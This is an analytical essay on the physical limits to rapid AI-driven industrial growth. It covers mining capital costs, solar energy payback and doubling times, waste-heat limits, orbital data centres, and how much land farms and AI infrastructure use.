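Binder also calculated how fast the economy could grow if mining needed more capital per unit of output. The starting point is a growth rate of 0.788 per year, which assumes that plants run day and night and doesn't account for construction lags.

| What becomes harder to extract | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
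| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

For the first several doublings, he expects the copper group to need two to three times as much capital, and iron and other ores to need about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases reduce the growth rate by about 0.02, which adds roughly eight days to the doubling time.

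In his essay, Binder explains that mining is "only about 1% of output", so large increases in its cost do little harm. We can test this with a simple approximation. If an industry uses a share *s* of all the capital needed for growth, and its capital needs rise *m* times, then:

new growth rate ≈ old growth rate / (1 + *s*(*m* − 1))

The table implies that *s* is about 0.3% for the copper group and 1.2% for iron and the other ores, so Binder's explanation works for metals. But *s* is at least 13% for all mining and drilling together, because oil and gas wells need a lot of capital and every other industry uses fuel. Doubling the capital needs of all extraction would cut growth by about an eighth, far more than a figure of 1% suggests.

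Industry can also depend on a material that costs little. American mines produced $112 billion worth of nonfuel minerals in 2025, according to Global Mining Review, while USGS estimates that industries that rely on minerals produced $4.09 trillion of value, more than an eighth of the economy. Those industries could pay three times as much for minerals and still make most of their products at a profit, but many would have to stop production if they could not get the minerals at all.

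The formula therefore applies only while spending more money yields more ore. If copper mining reached ordinary rock and the whole copper group needed 1,000 times as much capital, growth would fall by nearly three-quarters. Industry can avoid this by replacing copper with aluminium, whatever mining's share of output.

One reader of the series calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. This is plausible. Rock contains around 4 milligrams of gold per tonne, so at Bardi's 10 megajoules per kilogram of rock, today's gold output alone would take over 200 TW. Palacios, Abadias Llamas and colleagues also note in *Producing metals from common rock* that the energy needed tends to infinity as the grade tends to zero. Binder groups gold and silver with iron, but his 1.5-fold increase for that group is probably too low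 for gold and silver.

The reader accepted that people would use less gold as the price rose, but pointed out that it is fairly important in electronics. Gold is the one metal for which existing stocks would help a great deal, because so much of it is in vaults and jewellery and is not used in industry.

### Slow mines and concentrated refining

Industry could run short of metal even with plenty of ore in the ground. Doubling the world's copper stock in five years would require mining 160 million tonnes a year, seven times current output. The Golden Standard's *Why Aluminum Was Once Precious*, citing S&P Global, puts the cost of new copper mines at about $22,400 per tonne of yearly output. The extra mines would cost around $3 trillion, less than a tenth of the $34 trillion of capital that Binder counts in the United States alone.

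Time is a bigger problem than money. The same newsletter reports that 127 mines took an average of 15.7 years from discovery to production, and the fastest took six. Robots could dig and build much faster, but permits might not come any sooner. Companies could start with deposits they have already explored, and factories would not need the copper that now goes into houses, so the delay should be shorter than these figures suggest.

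Refining is also concentrated in very few countries. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 important strategic minerals, with an average share of 70%, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* reports that China and Indonesia supplied more than three-quarters of the growth in refined output of the main energy minerals over the past two years. Rare earths are a partial exception. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) reports that companies are refining more of them outside China, though still in small amounts.

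China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and has since added tungsten and several other metals, according to Van de Graaf. Gallium and dysprosium now cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA, and geology cannot explain that gap. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has also caused a shortage of cobalt by limiting exports, according to Altiorem's *Global critical minerals outlook series*.

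Manufacturers can usually afford the higher prices. Mining Digital's *IEA* article puts critical minerals at about 3% of the price of an average electric car, so even if mineral prices rose fivefold, the car would cost only about 12% more. The greater risk is that a country can't buy enough minerals at any price and has to build its own refineries first, while its rivals' industries keep doubling. Export controls would do the most harm at the beginning, because a country would need magnets and motors for its first robots before it had any robots to build refineries.

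## How fast energy supply can multiply, and where sunlight and heat set a limit

An industry that gives up oil, gas and coal has to build other power sources, and building them takes energy. If a power source takes years to return the energy used to build it, the economy that depends on it has to grow slowly, however cheap everything else becomes.

### Energy payback time

The embodied energy of a thing is the energy it takes to make it from raw materials. A power source's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce its own embodied energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

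Suppose an economy spends all its solar power on making more of these panels. Each day the panels produce enough energy to make a tenth as many again, so their number can grow by at most a tenth per day. In general:

highest growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

The doubling time is then at least 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week for these panels. A real economy would grow more slowly, because it needs energy for other things too.

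The same reasoning applies to other industries, since steelworks contain steel and machine shops use machine tools. Binder worked out payback times from the 2017 American tables, assuming robot labour, plants running day and night, and no offices. He then repeated the calculation for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from present-day solar farms.

| Industry | Payback today (years) | Growth limit (per year) | Payback with solar (years) | Growth limit (per year) |
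|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.08 | 12 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.11 | 9 | 0.01 | 89 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 13 | 0.08 | 13 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Whole economy | – | 1.15 | – | 0.48 |

The whole economy grows more slowly than any single industry's payback time would allow, because that time counts only the industry's own product. For a steelworks, it is the time needed to make as much steel as its buildings and machines contain, but the steelworks also needs concrete, motors and power from other industries.

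With solar power, electricity becomes by far the slowest industry to expand. The economy's shortest doubling time rises from about seven months to 17, even before counting construction delays. This is why Binder's growth rates for an economy without fossil fuels were much lower than his others.

Engineering studies of individual power plants also find payback times of around a year. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said the best solar cells already take less than a year, and thin-film cells in equatorial deserts take about two-thirds of a year. He warned that fast growth lengthens these times, because industry would have to spread the energy used to build a panel factory, like its cost, over far fewer panels.

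Shulman still expected that energy supply could eventually double every month. Solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and around $1 now, and he thought another tenfold improvement was well within physical limits. He was extrapolating from past prices. Binder instead tried to work out an answer from the materials a solar power system needs.

### A panel that lasts one year

In the June 2026 part of his series, Binder designed a thin-film solar system to have the shortest possible payback time. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for making each material from what is in the ground. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed this. Using less material is therefore an easier way to save energy than making the material more efficiently.

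Most of the mass in today's solar panels is there so they can survive outdoors for decades. That durability is worth very little in a power supply that doubles every few weeks, and Binder's system only has to last one year.

The panel is much like the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper one captures visible light and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. Thin coatings protect the panel from water and scratches. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, slightly more than office paper, and takes about 4 megajoules to make. Nearly half of that goes into making the plastic.

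A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the panel converts 25% of this into electricity, and that dust, heat and wiring take away a fifth of the result:

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

At 40 watts, the panel produces 4 megajoules in a little over a day. The energy used to build the rest of the system takes much longer to recover, because that equipment has to store power for the night and carry it to industry.

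The iron batteries charge by turning ore into metal and discharge by letting the metal rust again. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. However, iron batteries need roughly a tenth as much material for the same storage, and iron ore takes hardly any energy to obtain.

With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the complete system generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days. Cables, towers and converters account for 6.6 of these days, batteries for 2.0 and panels for 1.8. Without batteries it would take 12.3 days, because the line would have to carry the midday peak and so need about two and a half times as much metal in its conductors.

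### From payback time to doubling time

Factories have to make the panels, and building the factories takes energy too. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average factory is less than three weeks old and has not made much yet.

Aluminium smelting is the largest of these energy uses in Binder's design. A smelting cell takes 2.6 million megajoules to build and makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 million megajoules to produce. The cell has to run for about 16 days before the energy used to produce its aluminium equals the energy used to build the cell. Binder calls this its breakeven time.

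He estimated breakeven times for 36 processes, from copper refining to laying out the panels, and combined them in one equation:

*g* = 1 / (*T* + *Sg*)

Here *T* is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. Each process adds some days to the payback time, and *S* is the sum of those days, each multiplied by the breakeven time of its process, which comes to 154 days squared. The term *Sg* increases with growth, because faster growth leaves each factory less time to make up for the energy used to build it. The equation gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Waiting for materials to pass through the plants and for new plants to open raises the doubling time to 16 days.

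| Design | Energy payback (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and lags (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no batteries | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, batteries | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, batteries | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

The payback times differ by a factor of seven, but the final doubling times differ by a factor of only two and a half. For power used on site, most of the doubling time comes from building factories and waiting for them.

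These figures assume that all the plants are next to one another. When Binder allowed up to 12 days for transport and waiting between consecutive steps, the doubling time for all four designs stayed between about ten days and a month.

### What nobody has demonstrated

Nobody makes such panels on a large scale. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Binder expects complete panels to reach 22–25%, and he used 25%, the top of that range. A thin plastic film also has to keep water away from the crystals for a year in sun and wind.

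Even if the panels lasted only three months, replacing them would use about 2% of the system's output, because they account for only 1.8 days of the energy payback time. But robots would have to lay out every field four times a year, and the plan would fail if the panels lasted only days.

The battery needs a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, much less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder says a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, a modest loss.

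The factories are harder to judge. Binder again relied on Claude, which designed the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and estimated how long robots would take to build it. Claude estimated two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest, which have to warm up slowly so that their linings don't crack. Earlier in the series, Binder had expected robots to need three to six months for most structures.

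The result does not depend much on this. If every factory took six months to build, Binder's equation would give a doubling time of about 33 days. He also tried replacing Claude's light factories with ones that need as much capital as today's, and got 32 days without lags. With both changes, the doubling time is roughly two months, still much shorter than his estimates for the economy as a whole.

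Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more studies of what AI could build and how fast, and describes Binder's as the only public example of the kind it proposes. It also gives cases where this sort of engineering on paper worked. In 1903, for instance, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. But Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Until someone repeats Binder's calculation independently, "weeks" is a plausible result from one study, supported only by Shulman's much rougher guess of a month.

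### Machinery may be slower than energy

Even if the power supply can double in weeks, other parts of industry may grow more slowly. Vehicles, robots and chips need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Binder thinks they could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, but he finds them harder to analyse from physics alone.

By his input-output figures, completely free energy would raise the highest growth rate with today's machinery only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. The doubling time would still be five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The main benefit of the thin panels is that industry could give up fossil fuels without its growth rate falling to 0.48.

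Binder also considered nuclear power. At the physical limits, a nuclear plant, like a solar panel, could within weeks produce as much energy as it took to build. But nuclear plants are large and slow to build. If the economy doubled every year and plants took five years to build, those under construction would need 31 times the capacity of the working ones. Small, mass-produced reactors might avoid this problem, but solar panels are easier to build in small units.

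More exotic technology might not shorten the doubling time much. Algae can double within hours on sunlight, but they don't produce electricity or send energy anywhere. Binder argues that even machines built molecule by molecule would need batteries and power lines, and so would take weeks to double. He cannot rule out that they could double in several days if they used all their power where they captured it.

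### How much sunlight there is

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. At 40 watts per square metre, panels covering all of it would produce about 6 PW. That is about 330 times the 18 TW the world uses now, or a little more than eight doublings.

This estimate is generous because it assumes that Norway and Antarctica are as sunny as a good solar site and leaves no room for anything but solar panels. But most sunlight falls on the sea, where panels could float, and better cells might exceed 25% efficiency.

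Two other estimates start from all the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, around 200 PW. Shulman assumes that people could harvest 5–10% of it, which is more than a million watts for each person alive. A million watts could run 50,000 computers as efficient as a human brain (20 watts each) or 10,000 robots as efficient as a human body (100 watts each). On Binder's central estimate, today's AI servers need about 400 watts to match one brain, so with present chips a million watts could match about 2,500 brains.

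Forethought uses 5%, or 10 PW, and divides it by 100 watts per robot to get its figure of 100 trillion robots. But 10 PW is more than Binder's panels could supply from all the world's land, so running that many robots would require panels at sea or much better ones on land. A robot body now uses about a kilowatt, and at that rate 10 PW would run only 10 trillion robots. Either number assumes that all the power goes to robots, which would leave none for the furnaces and factories that make them. Forethought expects energy to run short before raw materials do, but copper, at least, would run short much earlier than energy unless industry switched to aluminium.

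If industry harvested this much sunlight, it would use far more than living things do. Plants, plankton and solar panels together use only about 0.5% of the sunlight the Earth's surface absorbs, according to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and supposes that their share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy as it uses now.

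The factor of 3,000 makes sense for electricity, because it gives about 10 PW, as in the robot estimate. Applied to all energy use, it would give 54 PW, nine times Binder's estimate for all land. The remaining room for AI to grow has also shrunk since Forethought made the estimate. AI data centres were already using 30 GW at the end of 2025, nearly 1% of the world's electricity. Thirty per cent of 10 PW is 3 PW, about 100,000 times as much as those data centres used.

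### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, whether it passes through a furnace, a motor or a chip. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. It radiates more as it gets warmer, so extra heat raises its temperature until it radiates as much energy as it gains.

The Earth's surface area is 510 trillion square metres, so a new heat source of 510 TW would add an average of one watt per square metre. 510 TW is 28 times the world's present energy use, or less than five doublings.

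Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts per square metre and, on the usual estimate, eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. That is about 0.8°C for each watt per square metre. Heat from today's energy use adds only 0.035 watts per square metre, or about 0.03°C. If industry released 6 PW of new heat, it would add nearly 12 watts per square metre, which by simple scaling would warm the planet by more than 9°C.

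In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that nuclear plants could produce an enormous amount of energy, but that heat would limit them. With too many plants, "eventually the oceans would boil". This limit is harder to get around than most shortages. Aluminium can replace copper and solar panels can float on the sea, but no machine can use energy without releasing heat. Greater efficiency would let industry do more with each watt, but a twofold improvement would allow only one more doubling of output.

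People could raise the limit by reflecting more sunlight. The Earth receives an average of about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, so reflecting another 0.3% would offset about one watt per square metre of heat. Doing this with particles in the upper atmosphere could change rainfall, and governments would have to agree on it.

They would also have to agree on who may release heat, since heat from one country's industry warms all the others. Shulman compares the problem to climate change and suggests that states might receive heat quotas based on population, past economic output or a mix of the two. A fast-growing country would have a strong reason to ignore its quota, especially if its rivals were still growing.

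### Why the source of power matters

Nuclear plants release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. Most turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat. A limit on added heat of one watt per square metre would allow only about 170 TW of nuclear electricity. Burning fossil fuels also adds heat, but the carbon dioxide it produces eventually traps far more. Solar power stations in orbit would add heat too, because they would beam down energy from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

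Solar panels mostly redirect heat that was already here. In their essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. They warn that too much new heat could make the climate change abruptly, but they give no figure for how much.

Solar power can still add heat, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover. Pale desert sand reflects about 35% of sunlight. If a panel reflects 10%, then at a site receiving 200 watts per square metre, it absorbs 50 watts per square metre more than the sand did. This figure already includes the electricity, which comes from the absorbed sunlight and turns into heat somewhere else.

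| Source of electricity | New heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | about 3 watts |
| Power beamed from orbit | a little over 1 watt |
| Solar panels on pale desert (reflects 35%) | 1.25 watts |
| Solar panels on grass or crops (reflects 20%) | 0.5 watts |
| Solar panels on forest (reflects 12%) | 0.1 watts |

The solar rows are rough estimates. They ignore the reflected light that air and clouds would have absorbed anyway, and engineers could make panels that reflect the infrared light they cannot use. Clearing forest for panels would also release carbon. Even so, panels would add the most heat in deserts, where they would take the least farmland.

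If the land on average reflected as much sunlight as grass, covering all of it with panels would add about 3 PW of heat, or 6 watts per square metre over the whole planet. To keep the added heat below 1 watt per square metre, industry would have to stop growing at about 1 PW of power, when panels covered roughly a sixth of the land. So if people wanted to avoid even 1°C of extra warming and did not reflect more sunlight elsewhere, heat could stop the expansion of solar power well before land ran out.

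### Moving computing into space

Some industries could avoid Earth's heat limit by moving into space. Shulman suggests starting with computing, because AI can work in orbit and send only its results to Earth. He estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much sunlight and capacity to release heat as Earth.

A panel in orbit gets about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre, with no clouds and, in some orbits, almost no night. At 25% efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 3 square kilometres of panels in orbit, compared with 25 on the ground.

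Cooling is harder in orbit because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator at 60°C emits about 700 watts per square metre from each side, so a gigawatt would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of double-sided radiator. Zhu and Zhu expect large orbital clusters to need radiators of several square kilometres. They add that an orbital data centre has to run long enough to offset the heat released by its launch.

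Current projects to run AI chips in orbit are very small. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its AI chips as a test for its Project Suncatcher. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the satellite can run chips for only 15 minutes before they have to cool down. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* gives about 20 minutes, and reports that the solar panels produce about a kilowatt, enough for one chip at a time. The startup Starcloud had put a single Nvidia H100 into orbit a year earlier.

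The plans are much larger. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Blue Origin for 51,600. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* reports that SpaceX intends to launch the first of its Starmind satellites in late 2027. Nvidia announced the satellites' computer, Kyber Galaxy, at the start of December 2026 (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Each computer holds 72 AI chips (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy*).

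Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects that from around the end of 2028 the company will send more computing power into orbit each month than goes into service on the ground. Google's head of data centre energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, says data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth. SpaceX warned in its share prospectus that its orbital data centres might never be commercially viable.

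Launch costs alone would not explain a hundredfold difference. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate that SpaceX's launch costs have fallen by 95% since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram. Binder's $425,000 server costs about $35,000 per kilowatt, so launching it would cost as much as the server if the satellite weighed 35 kilograms per kilowatt. For launch to multiply the cost by 100, the satellite would have to weigh about 3.5 tonnes per kilowatt. Corio's figure may suit small satellites like Google's better than those SpaceX plans to build in large numbers, although radiation damage and difficult repairs would add to the cost of SpaceX's satellites too.

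Cost also affects when companies would want to move computing into orbit. SpaceX's finance chief told investors that new computing capacity pays for itself in less than a year at present rents. TechRadar reports calculations by the investment-research firm TIKR that this would take about a decade at ten times the cost, and up to a century at 100 times. As long as industry on the ground could still double every year, few owners would wait a decade to recover their money. They would move mainly when land, permits or heat quotas on Earth had become very expensive. Corio says permits and grid connections already delay American data centres more than a lack of power does.

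Moving computing into orbit would also do little to relieve the heat limit if most energy went to mines, factories and robots. If AI used 30% of all energy, the top of Forethought's range, and all AI computing moved into orbit, the industry left on Earth could grow by 43% before it released as much heat as before. At one doubling a year, that growth would take about six months. If AI used only 10%, it would take less than two months. Moving computing into orbit would help more if nearly all later growth were in computing, or if factories could move there as well.

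## Who uses the land now, and how much AI infrastructure needs

Industry that stays on Earth needs land for its factories and solar panels. The most convenient land is flat and close to roads and cities, and farmers already use much of it.

### How the world's land is divided

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes the standard figures on land use. According to its *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), farmland covered 48 million square kilometres in 2023. One-third was cropland, and the rest was permanent meadow and pasture, which includes wild grassland where herders graze animals. FAO's newest figure for forest is 41.4 million square kilometres, according to Xinhua's *FAO report urges large-scale forest, landscape restoration to boost food security* (2026).

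FAO counts deserts, glaciers and towns together as "other land", so the figures for desert and ice below come from Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). The lower figure for built-up land is the urban area in 2015 from FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025). The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Use or cover | Area (million km²) | Share of all land |
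|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 16 | 11% |
| Grazing land | 32 | 21% |
| Forest | 41 | 28% |
| Built-up land | 0.7–1 | under 1% |
| Desert and other barren land | about 20 | 14% |
| Ice | about 15 | 10% |
| Scrub, tundra, wetland and lakes | about 24 | 16% |

Farming takes up 32% of the 149 million square kilometres in this table, which is why people often say that it covers a third of all land. FAO's total is 130 million, mainly because it leaves out Antarctica, and farming's share of that is 37%. Our World in Data also leaves out deserts and other barren land, and farming covers 44% of what remains, which it calls habitable land. An earlier version, *50% of all land in the world is used to produce food* (Ritchie 2019), put the share at half of habitable land, partly because it classed more land as barren. Its title is wrong because it omits the word "habitable".

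Habitable land is a sensible basis for comparing farms with forests, but it is less useful for solar power because panels work very well in deserts.

The grazing figure is the least certain because it is hard to tell how much dry rangeland herders use. Grazing land ranges from rich pasture to near-desert.

Total farmland shrank between 2001 and 2023. Cropland expanded by about 0.8 million square kilometres, mostly in Africa, but pasture shrank by 1.5 million. Farmers still produced far more, because the value of output per hectare rose by over 60%. According to FAO's land and water report, cereal production more than tripled between 1964 and 2023, while the harvested area grew by only 10%.

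Farming may need more land again. FAO estimates that feeding the world's population in 2050 would take 19 million square kilometres of cropland unless farmers raise yields. In some places, yields could rise a lot. Farms without irrigation in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, get only 24% of the yield that good management could achieve.

Cities cover little land, but they tend to expand onto good fields. The world's urban area grew by 0.38 million square kilometres between 1992 and 2015. Almost two-thirds of that, 0.24 million square kilometres, had been some of the most fertile cropland, a type of land that covers only a ninth of the world. Builders of factories and data centres also like flat sites near roads and power lines, so they might well build on good cropland too.

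### What farmland produces

Half of all cropland grows food for people, 38% grows animal feed, and 12% grows fuel, fibre and other non-food products. Our World in Data bases this breakdown on Poore and Nemecek's 2018 study of about 38,700 farms.

| Purpose | Land (million km²) | Share of the calories people eat |
|---|---|---|
| Crops that people eat directly | 8 | 83% |
| Crops for animal feed | 6 | about 9% |
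| Grazing | 32 | about 8% |
| Crops for fuel, fibre and other products | 2 | none |

Meat, dairy and farmed fish supply 17% of calories, but Our World in Data doesn't separate the share that comes from feed crops from the share that comes from grass. Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?* has figures that allow a rough estimate. Of every 100 calories grown on cropland in 2020, people ate 45 directly, 40 went to animals, and 15 went to biofuels and other non-food uses. The 40 calories fed to animals produced only 5 calories of meat, dairy and eggs.

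If the 45 calories that people ate directly were 83% of their diet, the whole diet was about 54 calories, and animals supplied 9 of them. Feed crops account for 5 of those 9, and grass and scraps account for the other 4. Grazing land therefore supplies about 8% of human calories and takes up a fifth of the world's land. The split is approximate because the two sources cover different years and products.

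Animals and farmed fish provide 38% of people's protein, so counting only calories understates how useful livestock is. Much grazing land is also too dry or steep for crops. Even so, the world could grow a lot more food for people on the same land by feeding less of its grain to animals. Instead, the share of crop calories available to people has fallen. Project Drawdown's *Only half of calories produced on croplands are available for human consumption* reports that crops produced about 24% more calories in 2020 than in 2010, while the calories available to people rose by only 17%.

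Farming also takes 72% of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers, according to FAO. Industry takes 16%, and services, including household supply, 12%. Irrigated land is less than a quarter of cropland but produces 48% of the value of all crops, so building on an irrigated hectare removes, on average, about three times as much crop value as building on a rain-fed one.

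Ecologists usually estimate that people take or prevent about a quarter of the plant growth that land would otherwise produce each year. This includes what people and their animals harvest and the growth lost where fields and roads have replaced more productive vegetation.

### Data centres and their power supply

Data centres need very little land by comparison. In a blog post from May 2026, Andy Masley estimates that all American data centres will occupy about 1,400 square miles (3,600 square kilometres) by 2028. The buildings will cover only about 25 square miles of that. A new site typically takes 1.5 to 3 acres per megawatt of computing.

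The power supply can take far more land than the site, depending on the source. The power density of land is the average power obtained per square metre of ground. An acre is 4,047 square metres, so the conversion is:

watts per square metre = 247 / acres per megawatt

In *China is killing the US on energy*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Casey Handmer estimated how much land a solar-powered data centre needs. Handmer runs Terraform Industries, which is developing synthetic fuels made with solar power. He starts with a one-megawatt rack of computers and six large batteries that can run it for 24 hours. Solar panels in Texas produce about a quarter of their peak power on average, so the rack needs 4 megawatts of panels, which he puts on 4 acres. To keep the computers running 99.99% of the time, even in midwinter, he uses 2.5 times as many panels, which need 10 acres. At that rate,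 a five-gigawatt data centre would need 50,000 acres, or about 200 square kilometres. Handmer has also used 20 acres per megawatt.

The lower figure would require panels to cover practically all the ground. A megawatt of panels on one acre is 247 watts of peak power per square metre, about what a panel with 25% efficiency produces in full sun. Most solar farms leave gaps so that the rows don't shade each other.

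Masley uses Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's measurements of 736 American solar plants built between 2007 and 2019. The median plant with fixed panels produced 447 megawatt-hours per acre per year, an average of 51 kilowatts per acre. At that rate, a megawatt takes about 20 acres before adding any panels for winter. Masley allows 1.5 to 3 times as much land for a reliable supply, or roughly 30 to 60 acres. Newer plants are denser, so a plant built today probably needs an amount of land between his range and Handmer's.

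| Source | Acres per megawatt | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 0.05–0.3 | 800–5,000 |
| Nuclear plant | 1 | 250 |
| Solar with batteries, Handmer | 10–20 | 12–25 |
| Solar with batteries, from measured plants | 30–60 | 4–8 |
| Maize, as food | about 440 | 0.6 |
| Maize, as ethanol | about 670 | 0.4 |

Masley's figures for gas are inconsistent. He gives 0.05 acres per megawatt, but his total of 12 to 40 square miles for 80 gigawatts implies 0.1 to 0.3. Even the highest figure adds no more than a fifth to the land a new data centre needs, so the difference matters little here. The gas and nuclear rows count only the power plants, not the wells, pipelines and mines that supply them. Solar panels would need 3 to 40 times as much land as the data centre they power.

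How much land AI takes in the next few years therefore depends mostly on how companies power it. Handmer expected most data centres begun in 2027 to run mainly on solar power, because gas turbines were sold out until about 2030. Patel objected that the companies paying for the data centres were choosing gas.

The maize rows are for a very good field. American farmers harvested an average of 186.5 bushels per acre in 2025, or about 11.7 tonnes per hectare. At roughly 15 megajoules per kilogram, this gives a little under 0.6 watts per square metre, averaged over the year. A hectare could supply the calories for about 50 people. Solar panels produce so much more energy because they turn about a fifth of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, while a crop stores well under 1% in its grain.

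Robots would need little land to run compared with the land that feeds the people they replaced. FAO puts the world's cropland at 0.19 hectares (1,900 square metres) per person, not counting pasture. On Binder's figures, a robot that replaces four people uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its computing, and supplying that with solar power would take between about 55 and 330 square metres. The mines and factories that built the robots would also need power.

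### Seventy-seven times the land

Masley notes that American farmland shrank from 945 million acres in 2000 to 876 million in 2024, a loss of about 108,000 square miles. That is 77 times the 1,400 square miles he expects data centres to occupy in 2028.

Masley writes that farmers "sold" this land, but the figure is the net change in farmland. Farmers often sell land to each other, which doesn't change that figure, and some of the lost farmland may have gone out of use. Masley attributes the whole decline to rising yields. American maize yields have grown more than sevenfold since the 1930s, which explains how farmers could produce more on less land, but not what happened to the land they gave up.

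The figure of 1,400 square miles is less certain because nobody keeps a record of how much land belongs to American data centres. Masley estimated it by starting with about 300,000 acres for existing sites and adding 1,500 to 3,000 acres for each new gigawatt, up to a total of about 85 gigawatts. His text dates this total to 2028, but the forecasts he uses for it are for 2030.

Masley's total also doesn't follow from his inputs. The country had between 25 and 40 gigawatts of data centre capacity when he made the estimate, depending on the source and year, so reaching 85 would take 45 to 60 more. That would need 70,000 to 180,000 acres, and adding the existing sites gives 370,000 to 480,000 acres, but his range is 600,000 to 1,000,000. With his inputs, data centres would occupy 600 to 750 square miles and the lost farmland would be around 140 to 190 times as large, so the mistake makes his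 case look weaker than it is.

Powering the data centres with solar would change the comparison much more. Masley expects American data centres to use about 450 terawatt-hours in 2028, which requires an average supply of 55 gigawatts, including grid losses. At Handmer's 10 to 20 acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 860 to 1,720 square miles. Masley's estimate is 2,500 to 5,000 square miles. Adding the panels to Masley's 1,400 square miles for the sites lowers the ratio from 77 to between 35 and 48 with Handmer's figures, and to between 17 and 28 with Masley's.

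The country could easily spare this much land. Maize for ethanol takes up about 30 million acres, or 47,000 square miles, because the federal government requires oil refiners to blend ethanol into petrol. Solar farms on that land would generate about 11,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the electricity the United States now uses. The government pays landowners to keep another 40,000 square miles idle.

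Masley argues that people should ask whether one particular farm would be more useful as a data centre, not whether data centres should replace all farms. That is the right question while data centres use very little land. It would become less useful in an industrial explosion, because a ratio of 17 is only about four doublings. The solar figures also cover only data centres, and an expanding industry would need power for steelworks and smelters too.

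### All of today's energy from solar panels

Existing American solar farms produce about 12 watts per square metre, so the land needed to supply the 18 terawatts that the world now uses is:

18 trillion watts / 12 watts per square metre = 1.5 trillion square metres

That is 1.5 million square kilometres, at least one and a half times the world's built-up land. It would take up about 7% of the world's desert and other barren land, or 3% of its farmland.

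| Type of solar power | Watts per square metre | Area (million km²) | Share of desert | Share of farmland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's thin panels | 40 | 0.45 | 2% | 1% |
| Handmer's 10 acres per megawatt | 25 | 0.7 | 4% | 1.5% |
| Existing American farms, yearly average | 12 | 1.5 | 7% | 3% |
| The same with three times the land for reliability | 4 | 4.3 | 21% | 9% |

The last row is probably too high for a desert, where winters are sunnier than in most of the United States. Industry would also need less than 18 terawatts of electricity to do the same work, because car engines and power stations waste most of the energy in their fuel. But making synthetic fuel for planes and ships would use more electrical energy than the fuel contains.

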